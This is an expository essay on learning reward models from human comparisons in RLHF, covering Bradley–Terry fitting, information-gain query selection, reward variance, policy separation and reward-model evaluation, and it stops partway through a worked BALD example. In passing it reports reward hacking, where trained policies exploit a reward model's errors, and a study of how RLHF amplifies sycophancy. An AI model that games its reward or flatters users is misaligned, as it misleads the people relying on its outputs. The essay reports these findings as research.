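# Choosing which policy comparisons to show human labellers by the information they give a reward model

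## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system on a task whose goal nobody has managed to write down as a formula. People compare pairs of behaviours and say which they prefer. A program fits a scoring function to their answers, and a learning algorithm then trains the system towards behaviour that scores highly. Much of the early work was on simulated robots and video games, and the method became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one of several stages that now follow a language model's initial training on text, along with imitating good answers and practising on problems whose solutions a program can check.

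Human answers are the expensive part of learning a reward from comparisons. A good deal of research is therefore about choosing which comparisons to show people by estimating beforehand how much information each answer would give the reward model. This estimate requires a few ideas from reinforcement learning and information theory.

### Policies and rewards

A simulated robot learning to run is always in some state, given by the positions and speeds of its joints. At each step it takes an action and arrives in a new state. A *policy* is the rule for picking actions, and it assigns a probability to every action in every state. The record of states and actions from one run of the policy is a *trajectory*, and a short piece of a trajectory is a *segment*. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers,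 usually with later rewards counting slightly less. The return of a policy is the average return of the trajectories it produces.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives these definitions in full. They apply to language models with little change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Many methods for language models treat a trajectory as a single step.

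In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function. In this setting nobody can, so a *reward model* replaces it. A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that assigns a score to a behaviour. It is trained so that its scores predict which behaviour people prefer.

### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents the version that later work usually cites as its starting point. Three processes run side by side. In the first, the policy acts in its environment, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the current reward model predicts. The second cuts segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a labeller in pairs, as clips one or two seconds long. The labeller picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared.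 The third refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The policy then trains on the new rewards, and its behaviour changes, which produces new clips to compare.

The method needed surprisingly few human comparisons. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 were enough to come close to a policy trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each; in Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level. A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons in under an hour.

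Collecting comparisons repeatedly during training matters because gathering them all at the start can produce bizarre behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues found. In Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys. Liu and colleagues give the general reason that optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that were rare or absent in the labelled data, where the reward model has the least evidence.

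Developers of language models run the same loop more slowly. Lambert describes vendors delivering human comparisons in weekly batches over a contract of perhaps six weeks. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Lambert says the responses being compared should ideally come from a recent version of the model in training, but acknowledges that how much this matters is not well documented.

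### Turning answers into scores

People are inconsistent, so a reward model has to predict probabilities of answers. The usual link between scores and probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $A \succ B$ means that the labeller prefers A, $R(A)$ is the total reward of behaviour A, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If A and B have equal rewards, the probability that the labeller prefers A is 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. It rises to about 0.88 for a difference of 2 and 0.95 for a difference of 3.

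To fit the reward model, the training program charges it a loss for every answer, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it had given to that answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(R(\text{chosen}) - R(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If the current model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chooses A and 1.31 when the labeller chooses B. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise the total loss, which is the same as making the labellers' actual answers as probable as possible. If 73 labellers in 100 pick A, the loss on that pair is smallest when the model scores A almost exactly one point above B. Inconsistency is therefore useful up to a point. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a perfectly reliable labeller would reveal only the order of two segments, which may not be enough to recover the true reward.

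The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled their predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance of a mistaken answer shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward grows, but real people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the question. To account for this, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95 and changes the 0.73 above to 0.71.

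### From beliefs about rewards to beliefs about policies

A policy's return can also take the form of a sum over states, as Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, write it:

$$G(\pi) = \sum_s f^{\pi}(s)\, r(s)$$

The factor $f^{\pi}(s)$ is how often we expect policy $\pi$ to visit state $s$ (later visits again count for less), and $r(s)$ is the reward there. Only the rewards depend on what people want, so we can estimate the visit frequencies without labellers, by running the policy and counting visits. For a language model, the counterpart of a visit frequency is the probability that the model gives a particular response to a particular prompt.

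Because the visit frequencies are known, at least approximately, any belief about the rewards determines a belief about the return of every policy. Lindner and colleagues use the example of a robot that fetches food in a small grid without knowing what its owner likes. In a version with invented numbers, the cherry is worth 2 or 4 with equal chance, and the apple is independently worth 1 or 5 with equal chance. A policy that picks up both has a return of 3, 5, 7 or 9, each with probability one quarter. If an answer shows that the apple is worth 5, only 7 and 9 remain possible. The answer also shifts the believed return of every other policy that passes the apple, in proportion to how often it does so.

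### Measuring what an answer teaches

The probabilities that remain after the answers so far are the *posterior*. Bayes' rule updates them with each new answer $y$ to a query $q$:

$$P(r \mid \text{old answers}, y) \;\propto\; P(y \mid r, q)\; P(r \mid \text{old answers})$$

Each possible reward function gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the labeller's answer, measured by the answer's probability under the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, each starting at 50%. Clip A is worth one point more than clip B under the first hypothesis and one point less under the second. If the labeller picks A, which has probability 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, the posterior is 73% to 27%.

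*Entropy* measures how much uncertainty is left. For a quantity $X$ with possible values $x$ it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47, and a certainty has none. In the two-hypothesis case the answer lowered the entropy from 1 bit to 0.84. The opposite answer would have lowered it by the same amount, so before asking, the expected fall was 0.16 bits. This expected fall is the *information gain* of the query, or mutual information:

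$$I(X; Y) = H(X) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(X \mid Y = y)\big]$$

$Y$ is the answer, and the average runs over the answers the labeller might give, weighted by how probable they currently seem. Lindner and colleagues define the same quantity as a distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ and the distribution they would have if they were independent, so the gain is zero exactly when the answer is independent of $X$. Programs mostly compute an equivalent two-term formula whose first term is the uncertainty about the answer.

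A formula that scores candidate queries like this is an *acquisition function*. The designer chooses $X$. Very often it is the full set of parameters of the reward model, as in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024). *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still uses the same combination of Bradley–Terry answers and information gain about the parameters.

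### Ignorance and noise

In the two-hypothesis case, a clear answer yielded only 0.16 bits because the labeller might have made a mistake. If the hypotheses had differed by three points each way instead of one, the same question would have yielded 0.72 bits.

Two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse because both can produce a 50–50 prediction. Uncertainty is epistemic when some plausible reward functions put A far ahead and others put B far ahead, and more labels would resolve it. It is aleatoric when every plausible reward function rates A and B equally, so the labeller picks at random and no number of labels will make the next answer predictable. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a rule based only on unpredictability in effect selects the comparisons that labellers answer at random, which are also the ones people find hardest.

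Human comparisons can be very noisy. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two annotators judged the same 50 pairs of responses for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the pairs for the helpfulness task and 60% for the summarisation task, where guessing would give about 50%. The sample is small and the annotators were two of the researchers, but there is no reason to expect hired annotators to agree more often.

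Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a labeller may choose almost at random even when one response is much better, because the difference is hard to see, as when a fluent text contains a buried error. Xing's model multiplies the reward gap by an attention factor before the labeller responds to it. When attention is low, the number of labels needed to find out which response is better grows with the inverse square of that factor, so halving it quadruples the labels needed. A standard Bradley–Terry fit would estimate a small reward gap in such cases, even though the real one is large. Xing argues that choosing queries cleverly does not help if the labeller's attention stays the same.

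### Why the choice of question matters

An answer with two possible outcomes carries at most one bit of information. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, give this as the reason to select queries carefully. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely reward functions takes at least ten answers, and more than sixty if each answer gives only 0.16 bits. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) uses the same counting argument to prove that any method needs on the order of $2d \log_2 n$ comparisons to rank $n$ objects in a $d$-dimensional space. In one dimension, binary search achieves this by halving the remaining possibilities with each question. In higher dimensions, such halving is generally not possible. A badly chosen question eliminates far fewer than half of the possibilities, and one whose answer is known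 in advance eliminates none.

Each of those bits takes somebody's time. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips. Text takes longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) a plain judgement took just under a minute, and in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) a simple choice between two long responses to a difficult question took 419 seconds. At 419 seconds each, the 700 answers used to train a simulated robot would take about 81 hours to collect instead of under an hour.

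The price of an annotated pair varies widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts it at 10 to 70 US cents, Banerjee and colleagues estimate about $1.30, and Lambert gives a range from $1 to more than $10 as of 2026.

A label from an AI judge costs far less than one from a person. Banerjee and colleagues paid one or two cents for a synthetic pair, including the cost of generating the responses, and human data did not outperform synthetic data at any matched budget. This weakens the financial case for choosing human comparisons carefully, at least for chat and summaries. But a reward model trained on an AI judge's labels learns the judge's preferences, including any bias, so learning what people want still depends on human labels, which are scarce. Lambert reports that the industry continues to see human data as a major advantage.

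Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, to get a rough measure of uncertainty. They then drew many candidate pairs from the policy's latest behaviour, used every predictor to forecast the winner of each pair, and showed people the pairs on which the forecasts varied most. They called this "a crude approximation", and some tasks went better when they chose pairs at random instead. Kaufmann and colleagues later found that uncertainty-based selection often beats random selection, though random selection sometimes does about as well. Which rule suits which task remains an open question.

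Christiano and colleagues wrote that queries would ideally be ranked by their expected value of information, but they left this to future work. The expected value of information is how much an answer is expected to improve the final decision. An answer that provides more bits does not necessarily improve the decision more. For example, if every policy worth considering picks up the cherry, learning the cherry's value will not change which policy the robot should follow.

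## Matching the labels and telling policies apart

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still do little to improve a policy. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons to make simulated robot hands move more naturally. They set two requirements for the reward model, and a model can meet either one without meeting the other. It has to match the labellers' preferences and show a "clear preference over the existing policies".

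### Agreement with labellers

The usual measure of agreement is *accuracy*, the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the behaviour the labeller preferred. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write it as

$$\text{acc}(r) = P\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(r^*(y) - r^*(y')\big)\Big]$$

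where $r$ is the reward model, $r^*$ is the true reward and $y$ and $y'$ are a random pair of responses to the same prompt. Only the signs matter. A reward model that puts the better response ahead by 0.001 gets the same credit as one that puts it ahead by 1,000.

Accuracy is still a standard measure. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that covers 24 model configurations with 7 to 685 billion parameters, reports it alongside a stricter measure that gives credit only if the preferred response outscores every alternative. Accuracy tends to be modest on real human votes. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. The best reward model at the time agreed with 66.6% of the votes, while a rule that always prefers the longer answer agreed with 59.8%. These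 figures exclude ties.

### Three meanings of "telling apart"

*Reward variance* concerns a single policy. It is the spread of the reward model's scores over the outputs that the policy is likely to produce:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(y) - \bar r)^2\big]$$

with $\bar r$ the policy's average score. It also equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two outputs drawn independently from the policy, so it measures how far apart the reward model places outputs that the policy really produces.

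*Policy separation* concerns two policies and what we currently believe about their returns:

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\big|\mathbb{E}[G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)]\big|}{\operatorname{SD}[G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)]}$$

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the reward functions that are still plausible. In the earlier example of the robot that fetches food, an apple is worth 1 or 5 and a cherry 2 or 4. Fetching only the apple and fetching only the cherry both have an expected return of 3, so the separation between these two policies is zero. If the owner's answers show that the apple is worth 5, the apple policy's return is higher by 1 or 3, and the separation rises to 2. Uncertainty that two policies share doesn't affect their separation, because the value of a cherry that both pick up, for example, cancels out when their returns are subtracted.

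*Preference discriminability* is how easily a given labeller can say which of two behaviours is closer to what they want. Ding and colleagues showed five labellers pairs of videos and let them answer "Left", "Right" or "Not Sure". When one video came from an original policy and the other from a policy tuned with the final reward model, the labellers answered "Not Sure" in 50.9% of trials on the training tasks and 62.1% on new ones. On the training tasks, they preferred the tuned policy in 35.7% of trials and the original in 13.4%. Labellers can therefore miss a real difference between two policies in most single comparisons. Each comparison took 10 to 20 seconds, and about half of the labellers' time produced no preference.

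Reward variance and policy separation are easy to mix up because both describe differences in score. *p1* (2026), a study of how to choose a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), has a useful way to keep them apart. One language model under two system prompts amounts to two policies, and the variance of all the scores splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\operatorname{Var}(r \mid \pi)\big]}_{\text{spread within a policy}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\pi}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid \pi]\big)}_{\text{differences between policies}}$$

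Scores varied more within a policy than between policies on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but the reverse was true on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. When training used one AIME problem at a time, across ten problems, the reward improved most on problems where the system prompts truly differed in average score. A wide spread of scores under each system prompt does not help find the better one if the averages are the same.

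### How accurate scores can slow training

Suppose a policy has three possible outputs, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Output | Probability | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.495 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| c | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

Both models rank c above b and b above a, so they have the same accuracy on any set of labelled pairs. Model 1 has an average score of 0.0199 and a reward variance of about 0.0098, while model 2 has an average of 0.406 and a variance of about 0.162. Nearly all of the variance under model 1 comes from output c, which the policy produces 1% of the time. In most batches of training samples, the largest gap between two outputs' scores under model 1 is 0.02.

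This matters because of how the policy learns. Policy gradient methods, the usual choice for training a language model on a reward, make an output more likely in proportion to how far its score lies above the average. The simplest policy has one adjustable parameter per output, and a softmax function converts the parameters into probabilities. Without any penalty for changing the policy, the push on the parameter of output $y$ is

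$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

Under model 1 the pushes on a, b and c are about −0.0099, +0.00005 and +0.0098. Under model 2 they are −0.201, +0.195 and +0.006. The push away from a is about twenty times as strong under model 2, and nearly all of it goes to b. If every output has the same score, every push is zero. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes how developers already act on this when they choose training prompts. Some discard prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and others sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance.

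Razin and colleagues turned the idea into a bound for ordinary language models. Let $V$ be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time $t$ that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount satisfies

$$t \;\geq\; C \cdot V^{-1/3}$$

where $C$ depends on such things as the length of the responses and the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The bound covers the true reward as well as the reward model's own score. If $V$ is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. For the two models in the table, the ratio of variances is about 16.5, and the minimum times differ by a factor of about 2.5. The proof shows that low variance flattens the gradient and also the higher derivatives, so the policy cannot quickly wander into a steeper region. The result is only a floor on training time. High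 variance does not guarantee fast progress, and it certainly doesn't guarantee progress in the right direction.

A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward take arbitrarily long to rise by a given amount, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it rise quickly. The accurate model in the proof ranks every output correctly but gives all the likely ones nearly the same score. The inaccurate model scores a single good output far above everything else and gets nearly all the rest wrong, which would be unlikely in practice. The proof also assumes one parameter per output and exact gradients. The nearly equal scores are more realistic, because accuracy depends only on how the outputs are ordered.

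A third theorem shows that the better reward model can depend on the policy. Two reward models may each single out a different good output. A policy then learns quickly from the model that singles out the output it often produces, and hardly at all from the other.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They fitted five reward models to ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from Pythia's own outputs. They also made a copy of the true reward that kept every ranking but shrank the gaps between scores. They put all the scores on a common scale, because multiplying every score by a constant $c$ multiplies reward variance by $c^2$.

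| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted only to the policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted half to its own, half to others | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted only to others' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

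The flattened reward was perfectly accurate, but it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on a fitted reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with the average of reward variance and overall accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward functions, and including the deliberately flattened one lowers the correlation with accuracy, so the negative figure may not hold in general.

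The advantage of a high-variance reward model also ended with longer training. The true reward levelled off earlier and sometimes fell, because the policy had begun to exploit the reward model's errors, which is known as reward hacking. A further experiment used four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and policies of up to 3 billion. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every starting policy but the lowest score on RewardBench, a common accuracy benchmark. Policies trained on it gained the most by its own scores, without a matching gain in true reward. The best reward model varied from policy to policy, as the third theorem predicts.

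### Clear separation, wrong order

The rule that prefers longer answers separates many language models, but its ranking agrees only weakly with human votes. Frick and colleagues used each reward model to rank the 20 language models behind their Chatbot Arena votes, and counted the pairs of language models whose confidence intervals did not overlap. The length rule separated 76% of the pairs, about as many as several real reward models, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.34 with the ranking from human votes. The confidence intervals reflect how much the result might change with a different sample of votes. They don't account for doubt about whether length is the right criterion, and a wrong criterion can produce narrow intervals if it is consistent.

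Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, by contrast, had the lowest accuracy in the test, 56.6%, but its ranking of the language models had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking. Mistakes on single pairs largely cancel in an average over many pairs, as long as they don't favour particular models.

Accuracy on pairs also does not determine which policy has the higher return, because return depends on the size of the scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that responses that agree with the user can win nearly all of their comparisons and still have a lower average reward than responses that do not. For instance, suppose every disagreeing response has a reward of 0, 90% of agreeing responses have a reward of 3, and the other 10%, which endorse something disastrous, have a reward of −30. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an agreeing response beats a disagreeing one about 86% of the time,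 but the average reward for agreeing is −0.3.

Frick and colleagues also checked which measure predicts the result of training. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor, and the correlation between rankings of language models predicted almost nothing. The training method explains much of the apparent conflict with Razin and colleagues. The study used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Each reward model only selected those pairs, taking its highest-scoring response out of 16 and another at a randomly drawn rank. The training did not use the size of the scores, so reward variance could not affect the result.

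Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy, and equally accurate reward models led to different policies. How much the spread of scores matters depends on whether the algorithm uses the scores themselves or just their order.

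### When separation is a mistake

If outputs a and b in the worked example are equally good, the gap of 0.8 in model 2 is an error, and the fast training it brings does not make the outputs better. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this objection to seeking high variance. They call a reward model *oversensitive* when it gives different scores to equally good responses, and they argue that variance helps only when it comes from responses that differ in quality.

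They replace accuracy with two measures. Let $u$ be the true quality of a response, which they take to come in whole steps, and let $\epsilon$ be a tolerance below which a gap in score counts as a tie:

$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big[r(y) > r(y') + \epsilon \;\big|\; u(y) > u(y')\big]$$

$$\text{specificity} = P\big[|r(y) - r(y')| \leq \epsilon \;\big|\; u(y) = u(y')\big]$$

Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Several answers are correct, since the tournament has singles and doubles events. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of only 25% on this prompt. The 18-point gap between the two correct answers seems to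 reflect the players' fame more than the quality of the answers.

A reward model can have this fault even if it makes no mistakes on a benchmark. Suppose its score rises by a fixed step for each step in quality, plus an error that is always smaller than half a step. A better response then always outscores a worse one. But two equally good responses almost never get the same score, so with zero tolerance, specificity is zero. If the errors are spread evenly over their range, the best compromise is a tolerance of two thirds of a step, which gives an average of 5/6 across the two measures for responses one step apart. Rounding the scores to the right levels would bring both measures to 100%.

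Nobody knows where the right levels are, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them by scoring each response four times, each time randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's internal units. The variation between the four scores gives a rough estimate of uncertainty. Their program then groups responses whose scores probably lie within a chosen margin of each other and gives each group a whole number according to its rank. This slowed training from about 64 to 56 prompts per minute.

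On a set of prompts with several correct answers, the specificity of the reward model GRM rose from 41% to 79%, but its discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%. The changes were smaller for Skywork V1, whose specificity rose from 42% to 53% while its discriminative ability fell from 99% to 97%. GRM also fell from 83% to 35% on a stricter benchmark score, which requires every good answer to beat every bad one.

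Results from training are more favourable to rounding. In one experiment, a fifth of the preference pairs rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores overused these words and did worse on the main task. A policy trained on rounded scores hedged less and did not get worse at the main task. In 24 comparisons across four reward models, three tests and two training settings, rounding improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 and made no significant difference in the other 14.

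That is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because it comes from one base model with only three runs per setting. With Skywork V2, one of the 14 "no difference" cases was a fall from 51.6 to 33.4 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The fall was not statistically significant because the rounded runs varied so widely. Rounding the GRM scores raised the MATH result from 39.5 to 45.9 in one setting, but the model had scored 47.2 before any of this training, so rounding mostly reduced the loss from training.

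The objection is compatible with the findings of Razin and colleagues, whose best predictor of improvement combined variance with accuracy, but it changes how useful a wide spread of scores is. Some popular algorithms make the problem worse by rescaling the scores. GRPO, the algorithm in the rounding experiments, subtracts the batch's average score from each score and normally divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. In a batch containing only outputs a and b, a gap of 0.02 between their scores then produces the same training signal as a gap of 0.8.

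Rounding also hides whether two responses are equally good or the reward model has simply seen too few labels to rank them.

### Training and testing reward models on policies

Developers can train a reward model directly to tell policies apart, rather than hoping it learns to do so from labelled pairs. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this with POLAR, a method described in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They collect responses from a large pool of language models. Each training example has a prompt, two responses from one policy and a third from another policy. The reward model takes a reference response and a candidate response as input, and it learns to give a higher score when both come from the same policy. This stage needs no human labels because the researchers already know which policy wrote each response.

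People then rank three responses to a prompt. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. During policy training, the reward model scores each new response on how well it matches a reference answer.

POLAR-7B was 81.0% accurate on science and technology questions, compared with 54.8% for the best competing reward model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 47.4 on 20 benchmarks before training, 49.6 after training with a competing reward model ten times larger, and 56.3 after training with POLAR-7B. Training other policies only to imitate the same reference answers gave much smaller gains or none, so the references alone do not explain the improvement.

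In one ablation (an experiment that removes a component), Dou and colleagues left out the first stage, which trains the reward model to distinguish policies, and kept everything else. Accuracy on human preferences remained competitive, but a policy trained with the 7B reward model averaged 60.8 instead of 63.2. The 1.8B and 7B versions of POLAR also had similar accuracy but produced policies that performed quite differently, with averages of 52.7 and 56.3 for Llama. In both cases, accuracy didn't measure something that mattered for training. It is less clear that this was the ability to separate policies, because removing the first stage also removes a very large amount of training data. The first stage also only trains the model to tell that two policies differ, so it still needed human rankings to learn which one people prefer.

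Policies can also serve as a test. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, propose a score called PPAC, which checks whether a reward model puts a series of policies in the right order without training a new policy on that reward model. It starts from pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories and treats the preferred ones as the work of an expert. The procedure has four steps:

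1. Train a weak policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
2. Estimate from the preferred trajectories how good each action would be if the expert took over afterwards.
3. Shift the weak policy towards the better actions a little at a time, and save the policies along the way. With exact estimates, each one provably has a higher true return than the one before.
4. Run the saved policies, rank them by their return under the reward model being tested, and compute the correlation between this ranking and the known order.

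In a small grid world where an agent has to find a key and open a door, the true reward got a PPAC score of 0.98. Adding a small bonus for an irrelevant goal lowered the score to 0.64, and a large bonus lowered it to 0.48. A constant reward got −0.94. An earlier measure that only checks preferences between the two original sets of trajectories gave a perfect 1.0 to the true reward and both distorted versions. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, showed the same pattern. The expert is so much better than the weak policy that even a badly distorted reward ranks them correctly, and the distortion affects only the ranking of the policies in between.

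PPAC depends on a good estimate of the expert's action values, which is hard to get from few trajectories, and it can evaluate a reward model only in situations those trajectories cover. It also tests only order, so multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the score unchanged. A reward model with uniformly tiny gaps could therefore get a perfect score and still train a policy slowly.

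### Why separation has to come from labels

Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't change policy separation, because it multiplies both the believed difference between two policies and the uncertainty in that difference by 10. It does make reward variance 100 times larger, which may well speed up training if low variance was keeping the algorithm's steps too small.

Uneven stretching is riskier because it can reverse the order of policies. In the worked example, going from model 1 to model 2 changes only the reward for output b, from 0.02 to 0.8, and the ranking of outputs stays the same. Suppose one policy always produces b and another produces a and c half the time each. Model 1 gives them returns of 0.02 and 0.5, so it ranks the mixed policy higher. Model 2 gives them 0.8 and 0.5, so it ranks the policy that always produces b higher. Both models can be perfectly accurate on pairs, and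 rescaling can't show which one orders the policies correctly.

Labels can show which reward model is correct if they compare the right pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people should prefer b to a 50.5% of the time if model 1 is correct and 69% of the time if model 2 is. Starting from even odds, about 40 independent labels for that pair would typically give odds of 20 to 1 for the correct model. Labels comparing a and c wouldn't help, because both models predict that people choose c 73% of the time. The choice of comparison also depends on which policies are candidates. If the only candidates were always producing a and always producing b, no labels would be needed to choose between them, because both models already favour b.

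## Choosing comparisons by information gained about the reward

In the example with outputs a, b and c, comparing a with c gave no information about the reward because both reward models predicted the same answer. Expected information gain about the reward generalises this observation by giving every question a score. A program computes the score for each pair in a large set of candidates, shows the labeller the pair with the highest score, updates its posterior with the answer, and repeats the process.

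### The two-term formula

Information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the reward function, but it is awkward to compute directly from this definition. The entropy of a distribution over many parameters is hard to estimate, and the program would need a new posterior for each possible answer to each candidate question. With 500,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers for each, it would have to compute a million posteriors to choose one question.

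Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided both problems by rearranging the formula. Let $r$ be the reward function, $q$ the query and $y$ the answer. The information gain is the average, over reward functions and answers, of a log ratio:

$$I(r; y \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_{r,y}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(r \mid y, q)}{P(r)}\right]$$

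By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm equals $P(y \mid r, q) / P(y \mid q)$. Substituting this and splitting the logarithm gives

$$I(r; y \mid q) = H(y \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(y \mid r, q)\big]$$

Both entropies are now about the answer, which has only two possible values, and both need only the current posterior.

The term $H(y \mid q)$ measures the program's uncertainty about the labeller's answer. The term $\mathbb{E}_r[H(y \mid r, q)]$ measures the average uncertainty that would remain if the true reward function were known. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, and the difference between the two terms is the epistemic uncertainty. A question therefore scores well if the program can't predict the answer but the labeller would answer confidently whichever reward function is the true one. Houlsby and colleagues called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement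 (BALD) because it finds the questions on which the plausible reward functions disagree most.

To estimate the score, a program draws $M$ reward functions from the posterior. For each sample $m$ it computes the probability $p_m = \sigma(R_m(A) - R_m(B))$ that the labeller prefers A. The estimate is then

$$\hat I = h\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} h(p_m), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

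The information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. The same samples work for every candidate pair, so scoring another pair takes little compute.

Drawing the samples is easy when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. It is much harder when the reward is a large neural network, which requires approximations such as an ensemble. The estimate's accuracy depends on the samples. If they all give the same prediction for a pair, the pair's score is zero, even if that prediction is wrong.

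### Why an even prediction is not enough

Suppose the posterior puts probability one half on each of two reward functions. The table shows four pairs of clips, with the probability that the labeller prefers clip A under each reward function.

| Pair | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
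| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

Both reward functions predict a 50/50 split on pair 1 and the same nearly certain answer on pair 2, so a label on either pair can't show which function is correct. A label on pair 3 can, because the two functions confidently predict opposite answers. That label gives less than one bit of information because the labeller makes a mistake one time in twenty.

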